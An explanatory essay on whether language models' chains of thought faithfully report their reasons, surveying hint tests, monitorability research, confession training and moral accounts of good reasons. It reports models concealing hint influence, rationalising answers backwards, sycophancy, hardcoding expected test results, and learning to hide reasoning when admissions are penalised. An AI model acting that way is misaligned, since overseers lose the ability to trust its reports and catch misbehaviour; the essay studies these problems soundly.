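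Suppose a tester plants hints in 100 questions. The model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them, and 10 of those 40 chains of thought mention the hint's influence. The score is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The score excludes the other 60 questions, so a model that rarely follows hints and one that always does can both score 25%.

A low score on a hint test shows that chains of thought leave out a cause that affected the answer. Even if the score is high, the test shows only that the chains report this kind of cause, and the rest of the reasoning could still have no effect on the answer. Hint tests also use cues that appear in the prompt, which the model can cite. A lending model that learned in training to mark down applicants from a certain postcode has no sentence in the prompt to cite as the reason, so it might report the postcode's influence less reliably than it would report the influence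 of a professor's opinion included in the prompt.

### Changing or deleting the reasoning

To test causal relevance, researchers can delete a step from the chain, put a mistake in a step, or cut the chain short, and see whether the answer changes. To test causal dependence, they can replace the whole chain with three dots. In one example that Barez and colleagues take from Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023), a model had explained why the square root of 144 is 12. The researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", and the model still answered 12.

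An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the step did nothing in the original run. The model may have reached the same answer another way, such as from memory, as can also happen when a tester alters a cited document. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, and the unfamiliar text itself could change the answer.

A more invasive method changes the model instead of the text. Researchers train the model to forget one reasoning step, then ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the model probably used the information in that step to reach its original answer.

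### Predicting answers to altered questions

A chain that gives the real reasons should also help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. In a counterfactual test, a reader sees the question and the chain, then predicts the model's answer to an altered question. If the chain uses Pythagoras' theorem to find the perimeter of a right triangle, the reader will expect the model to answer 24 when the legs are changed to 6 and 8. A model that had only memorised the first answer might get the new one wrong, and the failed prediction would show that the chain didn't give the real reasons.

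But the reader might also predict 24 just because 24 is correct. A fair test compares this reader with one who hasn't seen the chain, and it is most informative on questions that the model gets wrong. Even then, the test can miss an omission. Zaman and Srivastava note that a chain can contain enough detail for someone to reproduce the model's answer and still not mention the hint that led to it.

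### Following the information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that need no planted hint. They ask whether the prompt affects the answer through the chain or around it. If P is the prompt, C the chain and A the answer, they want a chain to have three properties:

- It is sufficient if someone who reads it is left with little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
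- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing to what the chain already reveals about the answer, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- It is necessary if changing the chain changes the answer.

The researchers estimate sufficiency by giving the chain to a separate model and measuring how uncertain it is about the answer. They estimate the other two properties by blocking the model's access to the prompt or to the chain while it answers, and measuring how much the probabilities shift. They also calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's representation of each part of the text.

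One test of these measures compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The measures based on uncertainty and sensitivity also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the measure based on blocking the chain ranked it as less faithful. The agreement is weak evidence for the first two measures, because with only two models a useless measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly.

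"Complete" also means something weaker here than it does for Barez and colleagues. Suppose the false line about the triangle leads the model to write "5 + 12 + 13 = 32, so the perimeter is 32". A reader can predict the answer from this chain without seeing the prompt, so I(P; A | C) is about zero and the chain counts as complete, even though it doesn't mention the line that caused the error. The measure can therefore miss a hint that changes both the chain and the answer, though it detects one that changes only the answer.

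| Test | Main condition it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Completeness, for one planted cause | Every other cause |
| Changing or deleting steps | Causal relevance of those steps | Steps with an internal backup |
| Replacing the whole chain | Causal dependence | Causes the chain omits |
| Predicting altered answers | Whether the stated reasons generalise | Omissions that do not affect the prediction |
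| Information flow | Causal dependence and part of completeness | Hints that also shape the chain |

None of these tests measures procedural soundness, which someone has to judge by reading the steps.

### What hint tests have found

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose that position when it was wrong, which cut accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong options and never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint about the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought disclosed its use of the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

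Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model's chain of thought reached 4 step by step, with an intermediate value of 0.8. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. The chain of thought was a rationalization, even though the model wrote it before stating its answer.

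The 2025 figures no longer describe reasoning models in general. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran hint tests on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, not counting switches caused by reordering the options. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

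DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge may have had a broader idea of what counts as an admission. The last possibility matters a good deal because Young scored the same chains in two ways. In the main one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain depended on the hint. The other searched for phrases such as "the professor said", counted any match as an admission, and then passed the remaining chains to three other models.

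| Hint | Admitted, according to Sonnet 4 | Admitted, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the hint is a professor's opinion, the share of chains counted as admitting its use ranges from about half to nearly all, depending on what counts as an admission. A chain might contain a mention of the professor and a plan to work out the problem independently, and then end with the professor's answer. A phrase search would accept that chain, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint might not. A hint-test score therefore means little unless the researcher also explains what counted as an admission.

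Both methods show that models acknowledge some kinds of hint more often than others. By Sonnet's count, models acknowledged using a stolen answer more than twice as often as repeating an answer they had supposedly given earlier. Young also cites a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. One explanation is that models comment on what looks odd or improper. If so, a chain of thought is least likely to mention influences that seem normal, which a supervisor may also find harder to notice.

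Young also searched for hint-related words separately in the chains and in the final answers shown to users. About 87.5% of the chains contained such words, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence but systematically suppress it in their answers. The evidence doesn't establish suppression, because Young prompted the models to select exactly one option, and a short reply that names an option has little room for anything else. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer can't rely on it to mention an influence that the chain discloses.

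### Reasoning that survives a planted error

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested whether models' reasoning and answers stay consistent with each other when the reasoning starts with a flawed argument. For each of 7,186 problems in seven fields, the researchers wrote a flawed argument designed to lead to a particular wrong answer. A model first solved the problem normally. The researchers then put the flawed argument at the start of its reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

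A result counted as faithful if it met three requirements. The model's original reasoning had to agree with its original answer. After the flawed argument, the model had to stay consistent or explicitly identify what was wrong before changing direction. The flawed argument also had to change either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of results were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful results, at 73%, and Magistral-Small had the lowest, at 26%.

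In most failures, the model was inconsistent after the planted error. For example, it might continue from a false calculation and then give the correct answer without correcting the calculation. This happened most in code and mathematics, where only 24% and 28% of results were faithful, compared with 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a legal question allows several defensible arguments, while a wrong number in a calculation has to be fixed somewhere, and models often fix it without saying so.

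Their third requirement is questionable. Suppose a model reads the flawed argument, writes "that step is wrong, because the third side is 13, not 16", and returns to its original reasoning and answer. Its reasoning and answer both reach the same conclusions as before, so under the published formula the flawed argument had no causal influence and the result is unfaithful. Yet a careful reasoner should do exactly this, and the chain describes it accurately. The 49.7% is therefore better read as a failure rate on this test than as the share of ordinary chains that misreport a model's reasons.

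The researchers found no significant relation between accuracy and faithfulness after allowing for differences between models and tasks. So a developer who picks the most accurate model can't assume that its chains are the most informative.

### Whether an omission makes a chain unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have drawn overly strong conclusions from hint tests. They argue that a model's computation runs along many paths at once, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. A chain of thought that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false.

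In hint tests, three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answer. When the chains that failed this test were replaced with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In the forgetting test, at least half of one model's failed chains contained a step that affected the answer. The forgetting test is lenient, because it accepts a whole chain if a single step matters. Still, these results show that a chain can contribute to an answer without mentioning the hint.

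Their next argument uses a measure called faithful@k. They ask the same hinted question 128 times and keep the n responses that switch to the hinted answer. If c of these admit the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The researchers average this over all questions. It estimates the probability that at least one of k responses admits the hint. If 2 of 10 responses admit it, faithful@1 is 20% and faithful@5 is 78%.

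When the hint came from a professor, gemma-3-4b-it's score rose to nearly 90% with 16 responses, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. More responses made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because a model that sometimes mentions the hint probably takes it into account every time.

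But faithful@k rises with k for any model that occasionally admits using a hint, whatever the reason. If each response had an independent 10% chance of admitting it, 16 responses would include an admission 81% of the time. The researchers reply that if admissions were just luck, the scores should rise similarly for every kind of hint. They wouldn't if the chance of an admission differed between kinds of hint. At a 0.1% chance per response, the score after 16 responses would be only 1.6%, and the curve would look flat. Their results fit both their explanation and simple luck with different odds for different hints.

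The measure is also of little use to someone who reads a single response. Suppose a bank's system refuses people because of their postcode and says so in one letter out of ten. The system would score 81% with 16 letters, but nine out of ten applicants would still get a letter that doesn't mention the postcode. For an applicant with one letter, the relevant figure is faithful@1. The measure is much more useful to a supervisor who can run the same application 16 times and read every chain, because one admission gives her good reason to suspect the other 15.

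### How a hint can act through the chain

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through chains that do not mention it. They record the probability of the hinted answer under different combinations of prompt and chain. In this invented example, the hint points to B:

| Prompt | Chain | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
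| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 45% |

The direct effect is the 20-percentage-point rise in probability from adding the hint but keeping the old chain. The indirect effect is the 35-point rise from removing the hint but using the chain it led to. In the real experiment, the indirect effect of the professor's hint was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. Metadata hints mostly worked directly, while the black squares mostly worked through the chain.

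This is good evidence that these chains affected the answers. But a misleading chain can affect an answer too. Suppose a system reads the applicant's postcode, writes a memo that exaggerates the danger of her debt, and then refuses her because of the memo. The memo is a real cause of the refusal, but she would be wrong to conclude that her debt, rather than her postcode, started the process. Of the four conditions, the experiment supports causal dependence but gives no evidence about completeness.

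In a one-sentence reply, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable degree of it remains a dangerous risk. This doesn't answer the argument about selective description, although their definition partly does. It requires a chain to report only the causally important steps, and a hint that changes the answer is clearly important. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a chain must be complete to be faithful. Someone who wants to know why she was refused needs a complete chain either way.

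Barez and colleagues also asked how often researchers depend on chains being faithful. They collected 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought methods, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, and had GPT-4o classify the claims in them. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety argument relied on the chain as a faithful account of the model's computation, and this share did not decline over the period. The share was 14 of 35 for medical papers and 14 of 37 for papers on autonomous robots, which include self-driving cars. The conclusions of the papers that relied on faithful chains would be in doubt if those chains were unfaithful, but the survey doesn't show that they were.

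### When the reasoning matters to the answer

A person can add 2 and 3 without writing anything down, but most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. A mistake in the written work will usually end up in the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) found something similar in language models.

Researchers started with questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They changed one step, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. The model might ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed the error.

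| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Harder reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Without interference, Gemma was right on 86.5% of the school problems, 74.8% of the general knowledge questions and 57.9% of the puzzles. So the harder the questions were for the model, the more its answers depended on what the chain contained. The three sets aren't quite comparable, because the researchers changed numbers in the school problems and planted verbal errors in the other two. The general knowledge questions allow a cleaner comparison, since they all had the same format and the same kinds of error. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in a subject called global facts.

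Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. The second figure probably understates the effect of error type, because on the hardest arithmetic problems Gemma followed 64.5% of the numerical errors but only 18.6% of the verbal ones. Human reviewers also found that the automatic labels had exaggerated the rate for the puzzles, which they put at 24% instead of 44% in a random sample. The ranking stayed the same, with the puzzles still above general knowledge at 15% and school mathematics at zero.

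The DeepSeek model, which learned from the outputs of a reasoning model, followed errors much less often, and its rates did not rise steadily with difficulty. Its answers might depend less on the chain, or it might be better at checking its work. The test can't easily show which, because whether a response counted as ignoring an error or correcting it depended heavily on the instructions given to the model that labelled the responses. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which examined single steps in the reasoning of 16 leading models, suggests that at least some reasoning models depend on their chains. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74–88% of steps were necessary for the answer on five of six tasks. The figure was below 18% for general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus.

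The three models that Jia and Mu tested were all small, but the pattern is plausible for larger ones. A problem that one model can solve only by writing out the steps may be easy for its successor, which could produce an equally neat chain without needing it to reach the answer. Many everyday decisions, such as comparing a debt with a limit, are already easy enough for a model to make without writing anything down.

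The test also covers only the link between the chain and the answer, not why the model wrote those steps. The model that worked backwards from the hint of 4 might have depended completely on the 0.8 in its chain, and a reader would still have learned nothing about the hint.

### Monitorability

A developer may only want to know whether a model is about to do something it shouldn't, such as write a program that recognises the test cases, rather than why it gave a particular answer. Monitorability is how well someone can predict such properties of a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. If a chain of thought contains the line "I'll return the values the tests expect", the developer can predict the reward hacking, even if the chain leaves out most of what led the model to it.

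Monitorability is also easier to measure than faithfulness, because a tester can work out how useful the chains are without knowing anything about the model's internal process. She can run the model on tasks where she can establish independently whether it cheated, give the chains to a monitor, and count the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor flags 80 of 100 runs with cheating and 5 of 100 runs without, it has missed 20 cases and raised 5 false alarms.

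In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published an evaluation of this kind, *Monitoring Monitorability*. Barez and colleagues cite it among the work showing that chains of thought are useful for monitoring, and they recommend that developers keep using them that way. They also cite an argument that monitoring works best when a task is too complex for the model to do without written reasoning, which fits what Jia and Mu found about difficulty. The signal may not last, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

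A monitor can tolerate many incomplete chains because she usually sees many runs and needs only some of them to reveal a problem. Someone with a single chain has much less evidence. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) compared eleven methods for deciding whether a single chain is faithful, using more than 1,000 expert-labelled chains. It found that the task was harder for questions requiring specialist knowledge and for more advanced models.

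Suppose a lending system refuses 100 people, 20 of them because of their postcode, and its chains of thought mention the postcode in 25% of those 20 cases, the rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five chains then mention the postcode and 95 don't, but the postcode was still the reason in 15 of those 95 cases. If an applicant's chain doesn't mention her postcode, the probability that it was the reason falls from 20% to about 16%. If the rate were 90%, as for the best model in Young's tests, the probability would fall to about 2%. The applicant therefore needs to know the rate for postcodes in that particular system, and a rate measured with planted hints may be a poor substitute.

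## Training systems to report their own reasons

A developer could try to train a lending system to mention the postcode in its chain of thought, rather than estimate how often it leaves the postcode out. But training requires a way to score the system's statements, and nobody has a list of its true reasons to compare them with. Using people's ratings as the score doesn't solve this, because it favours the statements that sound best.

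Four recent methods replace the missing list with something a developer can measure or control.

| Method | What the developer measures or controls | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation training | Whether a reader of the reasoning can predict the model's answers to altered questions | The alterations cover the influences that matter |
| Information-flow training | How much the answer can learn to depend on the prompt directly | An influence that passes through the chain is readable there |
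| Self-consistency training | Whether the model's description of itself agrees with its behaviour | The description is specific enough to be wrong |
| Confessions | Whether a judge accepts a separate report of the model's failings | A true report is more likely to be accepted than a false one |

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, take the test in which a reader predicts a model's answers to altered questions and turn it into a training method with five steps:

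1. They pair each question with an altered version. In the simplest case, the original contains a hint, such as the user's opinion, and the altered version doesn't.
2. The model answers both versions.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question, the chain and the answer, and predicts the model's answer to the altered version. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
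4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain to state the hint's influence. It has up to ten attempts to produce a chain that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. Training makes the faithful chains more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The process then starts again, for up to six rounds.

Suppose a model answers B when a professor favours B, and A when the prompt doesn't mention the professor. If its chain contains only arguments for B, the simulator will predict B for the prompt without the professor, and the chain fails. If the chain cites the professor's opinion as the deciding reason, the simulator will predict A. Citing the professor's opinion every time wouldn't work, because the simulator would then be wrong about the questions where the hint made no difference.

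Hase and Potts score the results as √(r × s), where r is the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator detects and s is the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as not hint-driven. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this score rose by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the simulator's detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the chains of thought.

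Instructions achieved much less than training. The researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B, to reason faithfully, and in one version also described the test it would face, but training beat the best of these instructions by 25 points. Before training, Qwen3-235B and the far smaller Qwen3-4B both scored about 35% on kinds of hint that were left out of the training, so size alone didn't help. After training, the large model scored 70% and the small one 61%.

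The method doesn't try to stop a model from following hints. In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion, argued that the matter was minor, and agreed with her. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to her perspective, so it answered no. The second answer is as sycophantic as the first, but a reader can see that her opinion influenced it.

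When a model wrote the altered questions, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most, the gains were much smaller, with predictions improving by about two points. On two of the four sets, predictions improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its chains became more informative. Predictions did not improve on a general knowledge test. Gains were also small for hints against an answer. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% with hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% with hints against one, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect.

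Training on hints did not carry over to the other altered questions either. So a bank that trained its system to disclose when opinions in the prompt influenced its answers couldn't assume that the system would also disclose a bias against certain postcodes. The bank would have to train it on pairs of applications with different postcodes, which means it would already need to suspect that postcodes affected the system's decisions.

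### Making the answer depend on the chain

Jia and colleagues, whose measures of information flow need no planted hint, also propose a training method that doesn't score the chain. The model still earns its reward only for the answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a rewarded answer strengthens whatever helped to produce it, including direct routes from the prompt to the answer that bypass the written reasoning. The researchers tried four ways to weaken those routes:

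- The update mask hides the prompt from the answer while the training procedure works out its adjustments.
- The gradient mask leaves the prompt visible but prevents training from directly strengthening the answer's use of it.
- The CoT gradient lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the adjustments.
- FACT distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt during training, which makes relying on it less rewarding.

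They first trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the guess and seldom mention it. All four changes made mentions much more common. But a reasoning chain counted as mentioning the guess if it contained the guessed number. A calculation adjusted to reach that number would therefore count too, like the trigonometry solution that worked backwards from 4.

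In the second experiment, models repaired faulty programs and earned rewards for passing tests they could see. Under every method, they learned to write tables of the expected results. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, the chains almost never showed the table. With the other three methods, they often did. In one published example, the table follows a complaint about unhandled edge cases and is introduced as "a corrected version". A programmer would spot the trick, but the description is still misleading.

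The third experiment is the best evidence of a general effect, because the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics and added wrong hints only after training. The version trained with the CoT gradient followed the hints about as often as the ordinary version. But when it did, its chain showed the hint's influence at least implicitly in about 90% of cases, while the ordinary version's chains showed it less and less as training went on. The largest model in any of these experiments had 12 billion parameters, and the two masks already required too much computation to use on Qwen2.5-7B.

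### Changing the behaviour to fit the description

Pres and colleagues propose a general method for training models to describe themselves, though they report no experiments of their own. The model describes its behaviour and then responds to a set of test cases. A function φ equals 0 if the description matches the responses and −1 if it doesn't, and training maximizes the average of φ.

Suppose a lending system states that it doesn't use postcodes in its decisions. The developer gives it pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode, and the system refuses one application in each pair. Training can raise φ to 0, making the statement and the decisions consistent, either by changing the statement to say that the system uses postcodes or by changing the decisions so that it stops using them. Pres and colleagues treat these as separate aims, calling the first self-description and the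 second self-alignment.

Changing the decisions is a fault if the statement is meant to explain what the system has already done. A supervisor who asks why the bank refused people last year would get an explanation that is true of the retrained system but false of the one that made those decisions. If the statement is a policy for future decisions, the bank should want the change, provided the policy is good. The same training could also make a system follow the statement "I refuse people from this postcode".

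A system could also get a perfect score by stating that it weighs all relevant circumstances, because no pair of decisions could contradict this. Pres and colleagues warn that a model may avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be useful, and suggest rewarding helpful and specific answers as well as consistent ones. They also warn that people who judge consistency by reading explanations may accept rationales because they sound plausible. They cite a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani in which consistency training could worsen sycophancy in models built for such tests.

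Counterfactual simulation training has a similar loophole, because the simulator's predictions also improve if the model's answers become more regular. Hase and Potts tried to keep the answers stable by including the model's own answers to altered questions in its training data. They included a smaller share of these answers for the model-written questions (20%) than for the hints (80%), which may be one reason the model's answers shifted on the model-written questions.

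Information-flow training deliberately changes the model's behaviour. If the model starts to rely on the reasoning it writes, that reasoning becomes a more faithful account of how it reaches its answers from then on, even though the same reasoning would have been a poor account of the model before training.

### A second output rewarded only for honesty

A model that cheats on a task usually has a reason to hide it, because admitting it would lower the reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that reason. After answering, the model is told to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep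 the reward for its answer and earn a second one by admitting that it cheated.

The judge can be fooled, so the model might learn to lie in the confession as well. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty will usually be easier. In their example, a model faces a hard programming task. A genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the scorer, so cheating earns more reward on average. Suppose a false denial in the confession would also fool the judge half the time. The model could instead admit the trick, which is easy to explain and confirm. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, honesty in the confession earns more reward than lying.

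The argument assumes that the model can identify what it did wrong and show it to the judge. Its weakest premise is that the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials. A faked test is easy to confirm once someone points to it. But suppose a model writes a research plan that rests on a slightly biased assumption. The judge might accept "I found no problems" 95% of the time and follow an explanation of the bias only 60% of the time, so the denial would get more reward on average. A model that gets better at predicting what a judge will overlook will find more cases like this. The argument is therefore strongest for blatant cheating, and Barak and colleagues say that the more egregious and intentional the misbehaviour, the easier it should be to give convincing evidence of it.

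### What GPT-5 Thinking confessed

OpenAI trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it breaks instructions, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess about 22% of its violations.

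*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* breaks down the results for five tests of hallucination, in which a model states invented facts:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

On these figures, the model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but about one in five of its admissions was false. Both figures are approximate because the shares add up to only 95.3%. A user could treat an admission as a reason to check the answer, but not as proof that the answer is wrong.

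OpenAI also tested the argument about easy honesty by using a weak judge for both outputs. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to print the required number after each sentence, whether or not it was right, and the judge missed more and more of its failures. Over the same period the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures. This fits the argument, but a wrong word count is one of the easiest faults to confirm.

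Most failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about the model's sincerity, but a lending system still can't confess to an influence it doesn't recognise. Because a confession reports whether the model followed its instructions, a system whose instructions permit the use of postcodes would also have no reason to confess to using them.

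In January 2026, Barak and colleagues reported results from an improved version of the training. On most tests, the model became more likely to admit that its bad behaviour had made it fail an objective. Results got worse on a test that gave the model a motive to answer badly, mostly because it admitted its wrong answers without giving the motive. That omission is a serious gap for anyone who wants a system to report its reasons.

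They also gave confessions to a monitor whose main task was to detect the influence of hints and biases. In many cases, the monitor did worse with confessions than with chains of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. A confession answers a fixed list of questions, so it can miss something that a chain of thought might reveal.

Naomi Saphra, a researcher who studies language models, objects that the method assumes the model's chain of thought is faithful. In OpenAI's experiments, however, confessions still worked when the model had answered without writing a chain of thought, so the method doesn't need a written record of the model's reasoning. But a model can often find a broken instruction by rereading its answer, without knowing how it produced that answer. Saphra's objection is therefore still a reason to doubt confessions about motives and hidden influences, which are the ones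 the refused applicant would need.

### Rewarding reasoning for looking good

A developer who learns from confessions or chains of thought that her model cheats will want to train the cheating away. But if she lowers the reward whenever the model admits to cheating, she also penalizes the admission. Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions, like other monitoring tools, may lose their effectiveness if developers use them this way, because the training favours dishonest models as well as well-behaved ones.

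The same applies to any reward for reasoning that looks good. Suppose the lending system that refuses 20 people because of their postcode mentions the postcode in 10 of the 20 chains. Embarrassed by this, the bank trains the system with a grader that deducts points whenever a chain mentions a postcode. The system can avoid the deduction by ignoring postcodes when it decides, or by leaving them out of what it writes. Leaving them out may be the smaller change, especially if postcodes help it predict defaults. The system might then still refuse the same 20 people without mentioning a postcode in any chain. A supervisor could have identified 10 of the 20 from the chains before the training, but afterwards she could identify none, even though the chains look fairer.

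Counterfactual simulation training also rewards the chain of thought, but for helping a simulator correctly predict what the model does. A chain that misleads the simulator usually loses the reward, even if it sounds fair. A grader that scores only the text doesn't check it against the model's behavior.

OpenAI says that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. This is meant to avoid giving the model a reason to write chains that please the grader. Barak and colleagues describe chains of thought as under no pressure except to be useful for the task, whereas confessions are under pressure to be honest. The developer can still check the chains for problems, as long as she doesn't use what she finds to reward cleaner-looking text. Hiding the chains from graders may not protect them completely, because the same weights produce both the chain and the answer. If training rewards answers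 that never mention a postcode, the model may stop mentioning it in its chains too.

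## What makes a stated reason a good reason

Suppose the bank's training worked perfectly, and every applicant the bank refused because of her postcode got a letter that said so. Each applicant would then know the bank's real reason, but she would still have to decide whether it was a good one.

### True, relevant and strong enough

A hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, a woman of 30 and a man of 70. Both will die without the bed, and both have a 60% chance of surviving with it. An advisory system recommends giving the bed to the woman because she has more years of life to gain. This justification is normatively sound only if the stated reason is true, is relevant, and outweighs the reasons for giving the bed to the man.

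The woman may have a heart condition that the system overlooked, in which case she might not have more years to gain. False premises are harder to notice when they come from a faulty measurement. Babic and colleagues imagine a flu outbreak in which a hospital treats the sickest patients first, but its measure of sickness misses illness more often in Black patients. The hospital's claim to have treated the sickest first is then false, even though it followed its rule.

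Relevance depends on the standards that apply, which may be evidential, moral, legal or professional. Age is good evidence of how long someone has left to live, but a hospital's guidelines may forbid doctors to consider it. Babic and colleagues also describe John, who gives blood because the donation service will test it for a disease he may have. The test gives him a self-interested reason to donate, but it is a poor reason morally, because he puts other patients at risk when his own doctor could test him.

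A true and relevant reason can still be too weak. Knoks and Slavkovik use a standard example from moral philosophy, in which someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner passes a drowning child on the way. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which is why she owes her friend an apology afterwards, but the child's danger outweighs it. In the hospital example, the man may have waited longer for the bed. If the system mentions only the woman's extra years, it hasn't shown that she should get the bed, even if everything it states is true and relevant and its reasoning steps are valid.

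### Three accounts of a good moral reason

Moral relevance is the hardest of these to settle, because philosophers disagree about what makes a fact a good moral reason.

On one account, certain facts favour an action whatever anyone thinks. Babic and colleagues attribute a similar view to Derek Parfit, for whom normative reasons are objective, meaning independent of the agent's state of mind. If the woman's extra years are such a fact, doctors who thought otherwise would be wrong, however many of them there were. But the account doesn't specify which facts count. Suppose she would live another 50 years if she survived, and he would live another 12. The bed would then give her 30 expected years (0.6 × 50) and him 7.2 (0.6 × 12), so she should get it if expected years are what matters. If what matters is that each stands to lose all the life they have left, their claims are equal and the hospital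 should toss a coin.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an action is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. He tests a principle by comparing the objections individuals could make to it with those they could make to the alternatives. Suppose a man and a woman 40 years younger both need the only available hospital bed. The man could object that a rule favouring the young leaves him no chance of getting it. The woman could object that a coin toss halves her chance, though she has had 40 fewer years of life. Her objection is probably stronger, especially as he would have benefited from the same rule when he was young. If the patients were 68 and 70, this argument would have little force, and the older one could reasonably insist on a coin toss.

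In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls wrote about citizens who disagree about religion and philosophy but must live under the same laws. He thought they should settle fundamental political questions with reasons they could expect one another to accept as free and equal citizens. A public hospital could extend this idea to its policy on who gets a bed. The policy could not rest on "our faith gives priority to the young", but it could rest on either "save the most years of life" or "give everyone an equal chance". The idea therefore limits the reasons a hospital may give, but doesn't always settle which patient to admit.

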